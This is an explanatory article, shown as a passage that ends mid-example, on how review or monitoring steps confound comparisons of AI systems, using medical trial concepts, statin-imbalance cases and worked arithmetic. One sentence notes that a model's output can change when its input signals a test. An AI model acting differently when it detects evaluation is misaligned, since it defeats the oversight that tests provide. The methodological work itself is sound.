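# Confounding in evaluations of AI systems with added monitoring or review steps

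## How an added check can distort a comparison

An evaluation of an AI system usually compares two or more groups or conditions, called *arms*. For example, half of a set of patients might talk to a therapy chatbot while the other half wait for treatment, or two language models might answer the same exam questions. The *outcome* is what the evaluators measure in every arm, such as symptoms after eight weeks or the share of correct answers. If the arms differ only in the AI system, the evaluators can attribute a difference in outcome to that system.

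The arms often differ in more than the system under test. A clinician may approve a chatbot's messages before patients see them, a safety driver may sit in a self-driving car, or a second model may read the first model's answers and send some back for correction. An *added check* is any such step of monitoring, review, approval or correction around the system under test. There are good reasons to have one, especially safety. But if only one arm has the check, the difference between the arms mixes the effect of the system with the effect of the check, which is called *confounding*.

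Most of the vocabulary comes from medical trials, where the closest equivalent to an added check is a *co-intervention*. This is care or help, other than the treatment being tested, that people receive after they are assigned to an arm and that can affect the outcome. In a trial of a heart drug, a second heart drug that some patients start halfway through is a co-intervention. In *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues (2023) examined 164 cardiovascular drug trials from five leading medical journals and judged that about three quarters did not report co-interventions adequately. More than half gave no information on them. The trials with inadequate reporting also showed somewhat larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). This difference is small and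 the trials may differ in other ways. Poor reporting also does not prove that care was unequal, but it meant that readers of most of these trials could not check.

### What random assignment balances

Randomized trials assign people to arms by chance. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical trials. Random assignment does not depend on anything that might predict the outcome, including factors nobody has measured, so the arms start with the same prognosis on average. Chance can still make the arms of a single trial differ, but it does not systematically favour either one.

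Randomization balances the arms of a trial only as they are at the start. Suppose evaluators toss a coin to assign each patient to either a chatbot whose every message a clinician reads or a self-help app that no clinician looks at. Severity of illness will balance between the arms, but only the chatbot patients will get a clinician's attention, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the clinician's. A larger trial would only estimate their combined effect more precisely.

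In medical trials, the imbalance often arises because people know who received which treatment. The James Lind Library's *Co-intervention bias* describes how this knowledge can lead to biased use of other treatments. The Catalog of Bias entry *Performance bias* gives the example of a weight-loss trial in which people assigned to usual care were disappointed, which moved them either towards or away from changing their habits. *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs* (Gabriel, Ocampo and Sjölander, 2025) notes that a clinician may also be more willing to offer rescue treatment to a patient who seems to be getting nothing. It describes an idealised trial in which everyone takes the assigned treatment and nobody drops out, but everyone knows who got what. Such a trial still measures the treatment's total effect correctly, but it cannot separate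 the part that works through the body from the part that works through what patients and doctors believe. The clinician who reads the chatbot's messages creates the same problem in a cruder form.

Authors disagree over what to call this. Higgins and colleagues reserve "confounding" for common causes of assignment and outcome, as when sicker patients are more likely both to get the new drug and to die. In a randomized trial, only chance causes the assignment. Unequal care comes after the assignment and partly because of it, so it cannot be a confounder in that sense. The older name for the resulting distortion is *performance bias*. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, also defines confounding by a shared cause, but shows that analysts can bring it back into a randomized trial by adjusting for variables measured after assignment.

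Other authors use "confounding" more widely. Bührer and colleagues write that unequal use of an additional drug "may have confounded" the results of a large hormone trial. The European Food Safety Authority's draft *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* lists deviations from the intended treatment under confounding, and the HTA Glossary classifies *performance bias* as "a confusion bias". The terminology was already muddled by 2017, when Mansournia, Higgins and colleagues published a translation between trialists' and epidemiologists' terms in *Biases in randomized trials*. Cochrane, the organisation behind the handbook, has since replaced "performance bias" in its assessment tool with a plainer description.

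Here, confounding has the wider sense, which includes unequal co-interventions. The narrow definition is still useful in practice as a reminder that randomization, the usual remedy for a common cause, does not remove the effect of a check that only one arm receives. Similarly, evaluators of language models commonly give every model identical questions, which balances task difficulty but does not account for the effect of a reviewer who reads only one model's answers.

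### Three routes from the check to the result

*The check repairs outcomes.* If a clinician deletes a dangerous sentence from an AI system's answer before the patient reads it, the patient really is better off, but some of the credit belongs to the clinician. Hospitals use checks in this way on purpose. SHEA/IDSA/APIC's *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, recommendations from three American professional societies, endorse having an observer openly present during high-risk procedures, such as placing a line into a central vein, because the observer can correct a lapse immediately. A reviewer can also make outcomes worse by overruling a correct answer.

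*The check changes what people find and record.* Here the outcomes stay as they were and the count moves. Higgins and colleagues describe a drug that causes headaches. The headaches lead to more brain scans in the drug arm, and the scans turn up more symptomless tumours, although the drug causes none. Extra visits to a clinic have a similar effect, since each visit is another chance to notice something. The usual name is *detection bias*, which *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* defines as systematic differences between groups in how outcomes are measured. (For Bulbulia a measurement error that the treatment causes is a bias but no confounding, because treatment and outcome share no cause.)

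For harms, this route tends to make the checked arm look worse. If staff read every conversation with one chatbot but wait for complaints about another, they will record more dangerous replies from the first even when both produce them equally often. The potential for distortion depends on the outcome. According to Higgins and colleagues, an observer who knows the arm can have little influence on recorded deaths from any cause or on automated test results, but more on a judgement about an X-ray. An automated test still records only the cases that somebody submits to it, though.

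*The check changes the behaviour of whoever is watched.* This is the *observer effect*, also called the Hawthorne effect after a telephone factory near Chicago where, between 1924 and 1933, researchers saw output rise among a group of workers under intensive supervision. The evidence for the effect is patchier than its fame suggests. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to look for it. Most found some effect, but the studies were too varied to show much about its size or the conditions that produce it. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) draws on four reviews of such research and describes effects that are usually small and not consistent.

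The effect can be large for hand washing in hospitals. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that, with human observers present, staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 56.3% of the occasions that called for it in one phase of the study and 64.7% in another. With no observer there, an electronic system counting around the clock recorded a rate of 40.3% across 26,421 occasions. An electronic undercount is unlikely to explain the gap, because in the second phase the system recorded a higher rate, 70.6%, than the human observers working alongside it. Part of the gap may reflect the hours covered, since the unattended count also included nights.

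The effect of being observed varies too much to correct for with a standard figure. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that studies comparing open with covert observation found gaps of 7 to 16 percentage points before 2009 and 30 to 34 points afterwards. In AI evaluations, those being observed may include patients, doctors, drivers or the model itself, whose output can change when its input contains signs of a test.

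A single check can affect results in more than one way. The hand-hygiene recommendations that endorse open observation for correcting lapses also advise against using it to measure how often staff wash their hands in routine care, because being watched changes how often they do it. A clinician who reads a chatbot's messages may stop some bad replies, log others, and make patients more guarded in what they write. Some of these effects make the chatbot look better and others make it look worse, so readers cannot tell from the final score alone which way the check distorted the result, let alone by how much.

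### A worked example

The repair route is the easiest to put into numbers. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a system gets right alone. A reviewer then goes over every answer, fixes a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The share of right answers after review is

p + (1 - p)d - pf

The middle term is what the reviewer rescues and the last term is what the reviewer ruins.

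In an invented example, System A gets 70% of answers right on its own (p = 0.70). A reviewer then corrects half of its wrong answers (d = 0.50), which adds 15 points, and spoils 2% of its right ones (f = 0.02), which subtracts 1.4, so System A scores 83.6%. System B gets 80% right on its own and has no reviewer. System A's published score is 3.6 points higher than System B's, although without the reviewer it would be 10 points lower.

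Giving the same reviewer to both systems, or to neither, puts B ahead:

| | Alone | With the same reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 70.0% | 83.6% |
| System B | 80.0% | 88.4% |

The evaluation measured only two of these four cells, the top right and the bottom left. A's lead of 3.6 points combines a 10-point deficit to B when neither system is reviewed with the 13.6 points that review adds to A. An analyst could equally split the lead into a 4.8-point deficit to B when both systems are reviewed and the 8.4 points that review adds to B. The two splits differ because a reviewer has less to fix in a better system. Neither split can be calculated from the two observed cells.

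Review also narrows the measured gap between systems. If *d* and *f* are the same for both, the gap is multiplied by 1 - *d* - *f*, which is 0.48 here, so a 10-point gap becomes 4.8 points. Reviewing both systems in the same way is fair, but it may still hide most of the difference between them.

Whether review helps depends on how accurate the system already is. In the example, the reviewer raises the score as long as (1 - p)d exceeds pf, which holds until the system is right about 96% of the time. Above that, the same reviewer lowers the score and makes the system look worse than it is. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, cites a case in which an AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. If the AI was equally accurate in both conditions, the formula implies that people overturned at least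 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. The paper also reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which combinations of human and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### When the check belongs to the product

An added check does not confound a comparison if it is part of the product being tested. Higgins and colleagues warn that monitoring patients on a new treatment more closely than the others raises the risk of bias "unless such monitoring was an intended part of the novel intervention." If a company will always sell System A with its reviewer, the two form a single product, and that bundle is the right thing to test. A hospital choosing between the bundle and an unreviewed System B should compare the bundle's 83.6% with System B's 80%, but it would be an error to credit the bundle's result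 to the model alone.

Luijendijk, Page and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument in *Assessing risk of bias* about treatments that doctors add during a trial. If these additions reflect routine care, they are part of the effect of assignment and do not bias it. Luijendijk and colleagues still want trial reports to describe the added treatments in detail, because they may be responsible for the reported effect.

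The exception holds only if the reviewer in use resembles the reviewer in the trial. A loses its lead over B if the reviewer fixes fewer than 38% of A's errors, and a clinician who caught half of them in a trial with forty patients may well catch a smaller share with four thousand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. Review also takes time, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for evaluating research that people and AI do together, counts extensive human review among the costs of a result. It also separates what the whole arrangement achieves from what its organisation contributed.

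Whether to test an AI system alone or together with people depends on the decision at hand. In the language of trials, it depends on the *estimand*, the exact effect a study sets out to estimate. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for more testing of people and systems together, but grants that testing a system alone answers a different question and is still necessary. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which need robust testing on their own even though human operators will monitor the fleet.

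Models can rank differently with review than without it, even when they all get the same reviewer. The values of *d* and *f* depend on both the reviewer and the system, and a better system may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the reviewer fixes half of A's errors but only a tenth of B's, A with review scores 83.6% and B with review scores 80.4%, even though B is the better model. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's. A more capable AI can make the team less accurate, because the team's accuracy also depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers and how she weighs the two.

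## Unequal statin use in heart trials, and how trials keep care equal

Heart researchers have dealt with unequal care for decades. One well-documented example is the FIELD trial, whose main results were published in 2005. It tested whether fenofibrate, a drug that changes the levels of fats in the blood, prevents heart disease in people with type 2 diabetes. The investigators randomly assigned 9,795 patients to fenofibrate or an identical-looking placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

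The patients' usual doctors could still prescribe other drugs, including statins, which lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Simes, Voysey and colleagues (2010) reanalysed the trial in *A Novel Method to Adjust Efficacy Estimates for Uptake of Other Active Treatments*. They report that, averaged over five years, 17% of the placebo arm and 8% of the fenofibrate arm took another lipid-lowering drug, which was a statin in 93% of cases. By the end of the trial the figures were 36% and 19%, according to *Type2 Diabetes FIELD Results*, which attributes the rise mostly to new treatment guidelines in 2001 and a large statin trial in 2002.

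The fenofibrate arm had 11% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths than the placebo arm. The confidence interval ran from a 25% reduction to a 5% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. But the placebo patients used more statins, which reduce the risk of both, and this probably made fenofibrate look less effective than it was.

The two arms received different care even though the trial was blinded, probably because doctors could see their patients' cholesterol results. Among placebo patients in the top fifth for LDL cholesterol at the start, 57% later took a lipid-lowering drug, compared with 18% in the bottom fifth. Fenofibrate improves blood fats, so fewer of the patients on it would have seemed to need a statin. Doctors may well have applied the same prescribing rule to everyone and still treated the two arms differently.

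Bührer and colleagues give two examples of smaller gaps in statin use, both from trials of hormone therapy after the menopause. In the Women's Health Initiative, 23.6% of women on placebo and 18.2% of women on hormones reported taking statins at six years. The other trial, HERS, was a double-blind comparison of oestrogen plus progestin with placebo in women who already had coronary disease (Hulley 1998, *Estrogen Plus Progestin and CHD*). Statin use there was 22% on placebo and 18% on hormones. The hazard ratio for coronary disease (the event rate in the hormone arm divided by the rate in the placebo arm) was 0.99, or 0.96 after adjustment for statin use. Both figures are compatible with no effect. Relias Media's *HERS II*, a commentary on the trial's longer follow-up, notes that the investigators considered their adjusted and original results essentially identical.

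In all three trials, the placebo arm took more statins. Simes and colleagues list several other trials with the same pattern, including four in which the comparison arm took more of other blood-pressure drugs. In a 2016 commentary, JoAnn Manson and colleagues used the Women's Health Initiative to warn about such imbalances. They expect the problem to be worse in long trials and in trials in ordinary care, and they count unequal screening for disease among the causes, along with unequal drug use. *The potential for post-randomization confounding in randomized clinical trials* (Wonder, 2016) reproduces the opening of their commentary.

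### How far a gap in care can move a result

To estimate the size of the bias, suppose that statins cut the risk of a heart attack by 25%, that everyone starts with the same risk, and that statins work equally well with or without fenofibrate. If 17% of the placebo arm takes statins, the average risk in that arm falls to 1 - 0.17 × 0.25 = 0.9575 of what it would have been without them. If 8% of the fenofibrate arm takes statins, the average risk there falls to 0.98 of what it would have been. Dividing 0.98 by 0.9575 gives 1.02, so a drug with no effect would appear to raise the risk by about 2%. A drug with a true risk ratio of 0.89 would appear to have a risk ratio of 0.91.

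In general, if a share *q₁* of the tested arm and a share *q₀* of the comparison arm receive extra care that cuts risk by a fraction *s*, then

apparent risk ratio = true risk ratio × (1 - q₁s) / (1 - q₀s)

The same formula applies to an AI evaluation in which a reviewer reads every answer in one arm and corrects half the mistakes. Here "risk" is the share of wrong answers, and the example ignores any right answers that the reviewer makes wrong.

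| | Comparison arm with extra care | Tested arm with extra care | Assumed cut in risk | Apparent risk ratio if the tested treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIELD, five-year average | 17% | 8% | 25% | 1.02 |
| FIELD, end of trial | 36% | 19% | 25% | 1.05 |
| Women's Health Initiative | 23.6% | 18.2% | 25% | 1.01 |
| HERS | 22% | 18% | 25% | 1.01 |
| Invented AI evaluation | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

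The statin gaps are too small to create or hide a large effect. A reviewer who works on only one arm can distort the comparison far more, because everyone in that arm gets the extra care and the care is stronger. With such a reviewer, two equally good AI systems would appear to differ by a factor of two in their error rates. Extra statins in the placebo arm also made the new drug look worse, whereas a reviewer attached to the new AI system makes it look better.

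The simple formula agrees fairly well with the reanalysis of FIELD. From the observed ratio of 0.89, it gives a true ratio of about 0.87, a 13% reduction in risk. In the reanalysis, Simes and colleagues applied published estimates of each drug's effect to each patient for the time that the patient took it. Adjusting for statins and other heart drugs raised the estimated reduction in coronary events from 11% to 15%. Statins accounted for about two thirds of that change, so adjusting for statins alone would give a reduction between 13% and 14%. Adjusting also for patients who had stopped taking fenofibrate raised the estimate from 15% to 16%, with an interval that still just included no effect.

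The agreement is less close for HERS, where adjustment moved the ratio by 3% and the formula predicts about 1%. Women who took statins probably differed from the others in ways that the formula leaves out. In FIELD, too, the patients most likely to start a statin had a higher risk of heart disease, so the true distortion may have been somewhat larger than 2%.

### What poor reporting of extra care can show

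Readers can do this arithmetic only if a trial reports the extra care in each arm. Bührer and colleagues counted a cardiovascular trial as adequate if it gave the use of all the relevant drugs separately for each arm during follow-up, or stated that use was balanced. The relevant drugs were statins, blood-pressure drugs and antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, with a few additions for particular patients. Most of the 164 trials did not meet this standard, and they showed somewhat larger benefits than the trials that did. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.08 before adjustment and stayed between 1.07 and 1.10 when the researchers adjusted in turn for blinding, funding and type of trial.

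The 8% reflects differences in what trials reported, so it does not measure the bias that unequal care causes. Too few trials reported enough for the researchers to compare balanced with unbalanced care. An imbalance like the one in FIELD would also have the opposite effect, because extra statins in the placebo arm shrink the apparent benefit of a new drug and would have made the poorly reported trials look less favourable. Bührer and colleagues suggest that poor reporting may simply be a sign of a weaker trial. They also cite an older analysis with inconsistent results, in which trials that reported similar co-interventions, or none, had larger effects than trials that did not report on co-interventions.

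The formal ratings of bias did not show the expected pattern either. The researchers rated each trial for deviations from the intended treatment with RoB 2, the tool Cochrane's reviewers use. Trials at risk of this bias had about the same results as the others (0.98, interval 0.92 to 1.04), and so did trials with inadequate blinding (0.97, interval 0.91 to 1.03). So if an AI evaluation does not report how much human help each arm received, readers have no standard correction to apply and cannot tell how much of the result came from the help.

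### Concealing who gets what

*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. The James Lind Library recommends placebos for this, since people who cannot tell the treatments apart cannot knowingly give one arm more care. Blinding prevents favouritism, but it doesn't prevent unequal care that results from how well the treatment works, as FIELD shows.

AI evaluations have both problems. People usually know whether they are using an AI system, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to say so when this makes blinding impossible. Reviewers are easier to blind, because they can check answers from two language models without seeing the models' names, though they may still recognise a model's style. Even a perfectly blinded reviewer will correct more answers from the worse model, much as the FIELD doctors prescribed more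 statins to patients with worse cholesterol.

A *sham control* is an imitation of the treatment without its active part. Placebo pills are the simplest kind, and in some surgical trials the surgeon makes an incision but does not do the repair. For AI, the 2026 guidelines recommend a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. This separates the effect of the AI from the effect of a better-designed screen, but users who type a question and get no answer would probably notice the sham. A sham that gives plausible but useless advice would be more convincing, but it could also lead people into errors, which would make the real system look better by comparison. Some colonoscopy trials, which a later section covers, have used sham AI systems.

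Evaluators can also use a sham version of the check. A reviewer reads every answer in both arms and marks the corrections that seem necessary, but the software applies them in only one arm. Both arms get the same scrutiny, so the difference between them measures the effect of the corrections. With exam questions, the only drawback is the reviewer's time. With patients, the method fails as soon as the reviewer sees a dangerous reply, because nobody should let it through for the sake of the comparison.

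*Blinded outcome assessors* do not know which arm a result came from, so they cannot score one arm more generously. The 2026 guidelines recommend that evaluators remove identifying details from the work human graders see, shuffle its order, and measure how well the graders agree. They also recommend using the same scoring criteria for work done with and without AI. These steps help keep the scoring fair, but they do not prevent people from correcting outcomes before they are scored. If a clinician has already corrected a chatbot's answer, a blinded grader will mark the corrected answer as right, and the system will get the credit.

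### Giving both arms the same care

An *attention control* gives the comparison arm as much contact as the treated arm but leaves out the part of the treatment that researchers believe is active. In a trial of telephone therapy for depression, for example, the comparison patients might get equally long calls from someone who listens but teaches no techniques. If patients improve merely because somebody takes an interest in them, patients in both arms should improve.

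For a therapy chatbot whose messages a clinician reads, the comparison patients could use a self-help app and write a diary that the same clinician reads for the same amount of time. This would equalise the sense of being looked after, but not the clinician's corrections, since the app produces no AI replies to correct. Reading the diaries may also lead to treatment, because a clinician who reads about suicidal thoughts has to respond. If the clinician's contact helps both groups, the trial measures what the chatbot adds for people who already have a clinician's attention, which may be more or less than it would add for people without one.

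A trial's protocol, written in advance, can also set the *permitted care*. FIELD excluded people who already needed a cholesterol-lowering drug but let doctors add one later. Banning statins would have kept their use equal between the arms but denied an effective drug to people who came to need it. AI evaluators face the same conflict when they consider removing a safety reviewer to get a cleaner comparison.

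The alternative is to give the extra care to everyone. The ACCORD Study Group did this in a later fenofibrate trial of 5,518 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Everyone took a statin, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to add either fenofibrate or a placebo. Over an average of 4.7 years, 2.2% of the fenofibrate group and 2.4% of the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes each year. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.08).

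ACCORD cannot settle how large the effect in FIELD was, because it measured what fenofibrate adds for people already on a statin, and most FIELD patients were not taking one. Care that is equal between groups but very common can also hide an effect. The Relias Media commentary raises this possibility for HERS, where so many women eventually took statins that the statins might have masked a benefit of oestrogen. The HERS investigators found no difference between the trial groups among women who took neither statins nor aspirin, although that subgroup no longer had the full protection of random assignment. A shared reviewer similarly narrows the gap between two AI systems, as in the earlier worked example.

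An AI protocol also needs to say what triggers a correction. "Step in when a reply is unsafe" is the same rule for both arms, but it produces more corrections for the less safe system. Evaluators can instead set the same amount of review for both arms, for example by having someone read a random tenth of the replies in each arm and spend two minutes on each reply. The reviewer will still correct more replies from the less safe system. That difference comes from the systems themselves, so evaluators should report it as a finding.

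*Equal visit schedules* mainly protect against detection bias. FIELD's investigators saw patients in both arms at least every six months. Detecting harms equally is harder in a chatbot trial because people can use the chatbot at any hour and it records every conversation. Staff can search those records for signs of harm, but patients on a waiting list leave no records to search. The 2026 guidelines recommend using identical instruments to collect information about harms in every arm. In practice, that could mean giving every arm the same questionnaire on the same dates and separately counting any harms found only in the chat records.

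### Keeping a record of the extra care

None of these measures will make care completely equal, so evaluators should also *log the care* that each arm receives. FIELD's investigators recorded patients' heart drugs at every follow-up visit, which made the later reanalysis possible. The records also helped during the trial. In 2002, when statin use was rising and the two arms combined had had fewer events than expected, the investigators widened the main outcome from coronary deaths alone to include heart attacks, before they had seen the results for either arm.

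AI evaluators can keep better records than most clinical researchers. Software can store the original reply, the corrected reply, the reviewer's reason and how long the review took. When the test questions are separate, graders can score both versions and see directly how often the system would have been right on its own. This is harder in a conversation, because after a clinician changes a message, the patient answers the changed version, and nobody knows how the patient would have answered the original.

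A log of corrections does not record all the help people receive. People in a no-AI arm may use a public chatbot at home, and the 2026 guidelines suggest activity logs, screen recordings and restrictions on access to detect this. The log also omits changes in behaviour caused by being watched, such as a patient holding something back because a clinician might read it. Analysts can use good records to estimate the effect of unequal care afterwards, but only with further assumptions, which the next section discusses.

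### What the checklists ask about unequal care

RoB 2 is the most detailed of the standard tools on this point. Reviewers first decide which effect to judge. For the effect of assigning people to an arm, they answer a short series of questions about deviations from the intended treatment, and can skip some depending on their earlier answers. The table applies paraphrased versions of the questions to FIELD and to the invented trial in which a clinician reads every chatbot message but nobody looks at the self-help app.

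| Question in RoB 2 | FIELD | Chatbot with clinician, against app |
|---|---|---|
| Did participants know their arm? | No | Yes |
| Did carers or the people delivering the treatment know? | No | Yes |
| Did the trial context lead to deviations from the intended treatment? | Skip | No, the protocol includes the clinician |
| Were these deviations likely to affect the outcome? | Skip | Skip |
| Were they balanced between the arms? | Skip | Skip |
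| Was the analysis appropriate for the effect of assignment? | Yes | Yes, if everyone stays in the assigned arm |
| If not, could this have changed the result substantially? | Skip | Skip |

On these answers, both trials would be rated at low risk of bias from deviations, even though the arms in each trial received different care. The rating is reasonable for the question it addresses. FIELD correctly estimated what happens when doctors prescribe fenofibrate and remain free to add statins, and the chatbot trial would correctly estimate the effect of a chatbot together with a clinician. The rating doesn't establish whether the result in either trial was due to the drug or chatbot alone.

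RoB 2 has another set of questions for reviewers who want to know the effect of following the assigned treatment. One is whether important care outside the protocol was balanced between the arms. This question fits FIELD, but reviewers answer it only if participants or carers knew the assignments, so they would skip it for a double-blind trial like FIELD. In the chatbot trial, the question would not cover the clinician's work, which is part of the protocol. The remaining questions concern failures in delivering the treatment, people who did not follow it, and whether the analysis dealt with these problems.

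*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 34-item checklist for trial protocols. Under item 15d, investigators should state which concomitant care, meaning care alongside the treatment under test, the trial permits or prohibits. Other items cover who delivers the treatment and the comparator, the schedule of visits, who is blinded and how, and whether the investigators will look for harms systematically. Hróbjartsson and colleagues stress that they want a clear description of the plan and do not prescribe how to design a trial. A protocol like FIELD's, which allowed doctors to add statins, could therefore satisfy item 15d and still lead to unequal care.

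CONSORT-AI, from 2020, is a checklist for reports of clinical trials that test AI systems. It adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, such as the version of the algorithm and how people interact with it. One added item is an explanation of how the AI's output contributed to decisions or other parts of clinical practice. A report could meet that item by describing the clinician who approves the chatbot's messages, but leave out whether anyone did similar work in the comparison arm. The general checklist requires a description of the treatment in every arm, so a careful reader may be able to work out the difference, but none of the added items explicitly requires the comparison.

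The 2026 guidelines come closest. Guideline 25 says that conditions should be identical except for access to AI, and it warns against bundling the AI with extra training or a better interface. An appendix describes a "non-equivalent control condition", such as giving one group both an AI system and a structured workflow while the other group gets nothing. In another example, an enthusiastic researcher gives the AI group a fuller introduction to the study. The general rule clearly covers a reviewer who corrects the AI's output in only one arm, but none of the 33 guidelines mentions this case. Evaluators could cover it by stating for each arm who reviews the output, how much they read, what they may change, and what the other arm gets instead.

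The guidelines are also new, and nobody has tested whether following them improves studies. They cover only trials that randomly assign people, so they don't apply to a comparison of two language models on a fixed set of questions, even if one model's answers pass through a reviewer first.

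## What analysis can recover when one arm was checked more

Analysts have to decide which effect they want to estimate before they can use a log of reviews and corrections. The outcome of a task is Y(a, m), where *a* is 1 if the AI system does the task and 0 if the usual alternative does it, and *m* is 1 if a reviewer checks the work and 0 if nobody does. E[Y(1, 0)] is the average outcome if the AI did every task and nobody reviewed any of them.

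The *total effect* compares the two arms as the evaluators ran them. If a reviewer checks everything in the AI arm and nothing in the other arm, the total effect is

E[Y(1, 1)] - E[Y(0, 0)]

The *controlled direct effect* holds review at the same level in both arms:

E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)]

This effect has one value without review (m = 0) and another with it (m = 1). *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, notes that such effects are testable in principle, because an experiment could set *m* for everybody.

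An invented example has these success rates:

| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Usual alternative | 60% | 70% |
| AI system | 66% | 72% |

A study compares an arm that has neither the AI nor review with an arm that has both, and finds a difference of 12 points. In the full table, the 12 points are the sum of 6 for the AI, 10 for review and -4 for their *interaction*, the amount by which the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate ones. The AI's controlled direct effect is 6 points without review and 2 points with it. Crediting the AI with all 12 points would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of two without review and six with it.

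The interaction is negative partly because a better system leaves the reviewer less to fix, as in the earlier worked example. If the reviewer fixed a quarter of the failures in both rows, the combined score would be 74.5% and the interaction would be only -1.5 points. In this table the reviewer fixes only about 18% of the AI's failures, so those failures are also harder to fix.

The same arithmetic works when the comparison arm gets some review. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the general formulas. If reviewers checked a random fifth of the comparison tasks, that arm would score 62% and the total effect would be 10 points. The AI would still contribute 6, the extra review would contribute 8, and the interaction would still subtract 4.

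### Five ways to treat an intervention by the reviewer

Drug regulators have a framework for choosing among such effects. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common rules for drug trials, completed its guideline E9(R1) in 2019, and the FDA issued it in the United States as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the guideline, investigators should define the estimand before they design the trial. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists an estimand's five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and the intercurrent events with a strategy for each.

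An *intercurrent event* happens after treatment starts and changes what a measurement means or whether it exists. One of the guideline's main examples is a patient who takes additional medication. Two patients on the same drug may end up with the same score, but the score is weaker evidence for the drug in the patient who needed a second drug to reach it. Similarly, a good result is weaker evidence for an AI system if a reviewer had to correct the system to get it.

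Suppose that in the cell with both AI and review, the reviewer reads 100 answers, leaves 85 alone and rewrites 15. Of the 85, 62 are right. Of the 15, 4 were right before the reviewer changed them and 10 are right afterwards. That gives the 72% in the table, and 66% for the AI's original answers. The comparison arm has no reviewer and gets 60% right. The guideline's five strategies then give different results:

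| Strategy | Question about the AI | What happens to the 15 rewritten answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does the AI help when it comes with its reviewer? | Score the final versions | 72 - 60 = 12 points |
| Hypothetical | How much would it help if no reviewer were available? | Score them as they would have been without the reviewer | 66 - 60 = 6 points |
| Composite | How often does it succeed without intervention? | Count all 15 as failures | 62 - 60 = 2 points |
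| While on treatment | How well does it do until the reviewer steps in? | Use only measurements from before that moment | Needs repeated measurements |
| Principal stratum | How much does it help on tasks where the reviewer would not step in? | Leave those tasks out of both arms | Needs the comparison arm's score on the other 85 tasks |

The *hypothetical* strategy needs careful wording. FDA warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. "If the reviewer had not stepped in" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that there was no reviewer, so the AI's mistakes would stand, or that the AI made no mistakes worth correcting. Under the second reading, the AI gets credit for answers it did not produce.

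In this example, the *composite* strategy understates the AI's accuracy because it counts as failures 4 answers that were right before the reviewer rewrote them. A more cautious reviewer would lower the score further. The strategy also penalises only one arm, because the other had no reviewer to intervene.

The *while-on-treatment* strategy could suit a therapy chatbot, though it makes little sense for a single exam question. Researchers would use each patient's weekly symptom scores up to the week a clinician took over. If clinicians take over only in the chatbot arm, its patients will have shorter records than the others, and the sickest may have the shortest. The guideline advises particular care when the occurrence of such an event differs between arms, and recommends reporting how long patients went before it happened.

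The *principal stratum* strategy would compare the two systems on only the 85 questions where the reviewer left the AI's answer untouched. Both systems answer the same fixed set of test questions, so evaluators can look up the comparison arm's score on those 85. In a trial with patients, each person is in only one arm, so researchers have to estimate who would have needed an intervention in the other. If evaluators compared the 85 untouched answers with the whole comparison arm, the AI would appear to lead by 13 points, 73% to 60%, mainly because the reviewer had removed answers that were likely to be wrong. FDA warns against this kind of comparison because the people who have the event on one treatment will often differ from those who have it on the other.

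If the reviewer is part of the product, the treatment policy result is the relevant one, and it needs the fewest assumptions. The guideline suggests also reporting the share of patients in each arm who used additional medication. The equivalent here would be the share of answers in each arm that the reviewer rewrote. If the reviewer is there only because the system is still being tested, the hypothetical result is more useful. The hypothetical result also matters more when a developer claims that a new system is as good as an old one, because heavy review in both arms narrows the gap between them and could make that claim too easy to support.

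### Why adjusting for review can add bias

A log of original answers gives the 66% directly when the questions are separate, but analysts have to estimate the equivalent figure for a conversation or a course of treatment. If the reviewer checked every AI case and no others, they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of review by adding "reviewed or not" to a regression or by comparing cases with the same review status, because no two cases differ in only one of the two factors. If review happened in both arms but depended on how things were going, these methods can produce an estimate, but it may be wrong.

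Suppose that in each arm a third of the patients have mild illness, a third moderate and a third severe, with recovery rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. Neither the AI nor the staff who monitor the conversations affect recovery. Staff step in when a patient sounds distressed. In the comparison arm, moderate and severe patients sound distressed. In the AI arm, the chatbot's soothing tone keeps the moderate patients calm, so staff step in only for the severe ones.

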